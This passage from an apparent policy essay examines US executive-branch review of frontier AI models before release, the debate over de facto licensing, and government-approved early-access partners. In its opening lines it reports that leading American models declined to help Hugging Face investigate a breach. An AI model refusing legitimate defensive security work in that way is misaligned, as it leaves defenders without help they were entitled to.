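Defenders, too, may turn to a Chinese model when they can't use the best American one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after leading American models declined to help.

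### The June 2 executive order

Ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary way to delay a release. It asks developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for a cybersecurity review, up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners", according to CFR, a foreign policy think tank. Developers and officials choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

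An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days. An article in Lawfare recounts that the White House called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. One worry was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Sacks later said that 30 days would let companies take part without delaying their releases (quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets the change as a compromise between officials worried about security and those worried about falling behind China.

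The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the rules. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, said it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework reportedly leaves out open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If so, the government's review omits the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

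In his article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. No single step amounts to licensing, he writes, but the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After the ban on Anthropic's models, every other developer knew what might happen if it refused a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6.

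The government responds that the order creates no licence and no duty to take part. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its limited release as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. Jeffrey Kessler, whose agency sent the letter to Anthropic, told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global. But at the same hearing he reminded companies that his agency could limit a model's spread if they bypassed the voluntary process.

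That reminder makes the government's answer hard to accept. The order is not a licensing law, since a developer can lawfully release a model without asking, but the difference is small in practice for a company that the Commerce Department can stop within hours. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that, after the ban on its models, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. In some ways, developers would be better off with a formal licensing law, which could provide published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

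Conner wants Congress to let the government temporarily restrict a model's release, with public disclosure and review by the courts. Such a law would give foreign customers some idea of when they might lose access to a model.

### Choosing the trusted partners

If a developer withholds a model but lets some customers use it, someone has to choose those customers, so access again depends on who the user is. Anthropic made that choice in April. For GPT-5.6, the government had a say in each case. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about its partners' participation. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer.

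Approving 20 companies is much easier than checking the nationality of everyone who uses a chatbot. Officials can look at each company's business, ownership and security, and the developer can watch 20 customers closely. But the approval applies to the company rather than to the individual employees and contractors who use the model. Some of them could reach GPT-5.6 through Amazon's Bedrock platform, which put another company between them and OpenAI. It is unclear whether anyone checked these users individually.

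The choice of partners also determines who benefits from early access. A small hospital or an independent researcher is unlikely to be among the first 20 customers, though the hospital may run software that attackers will target and the researcher may study it. A company on the list gains a commercial advantage over competitors left off it. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government process to become the "long-term default".

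A short preview limits the risk of a leak. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each approved company has 50 users and each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 0.3% for 20 companies over 12 days, and about 3.4% for 40 companies over the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. But the calculation leaves out contractors, and outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview through one on the day Anthropic announced it.
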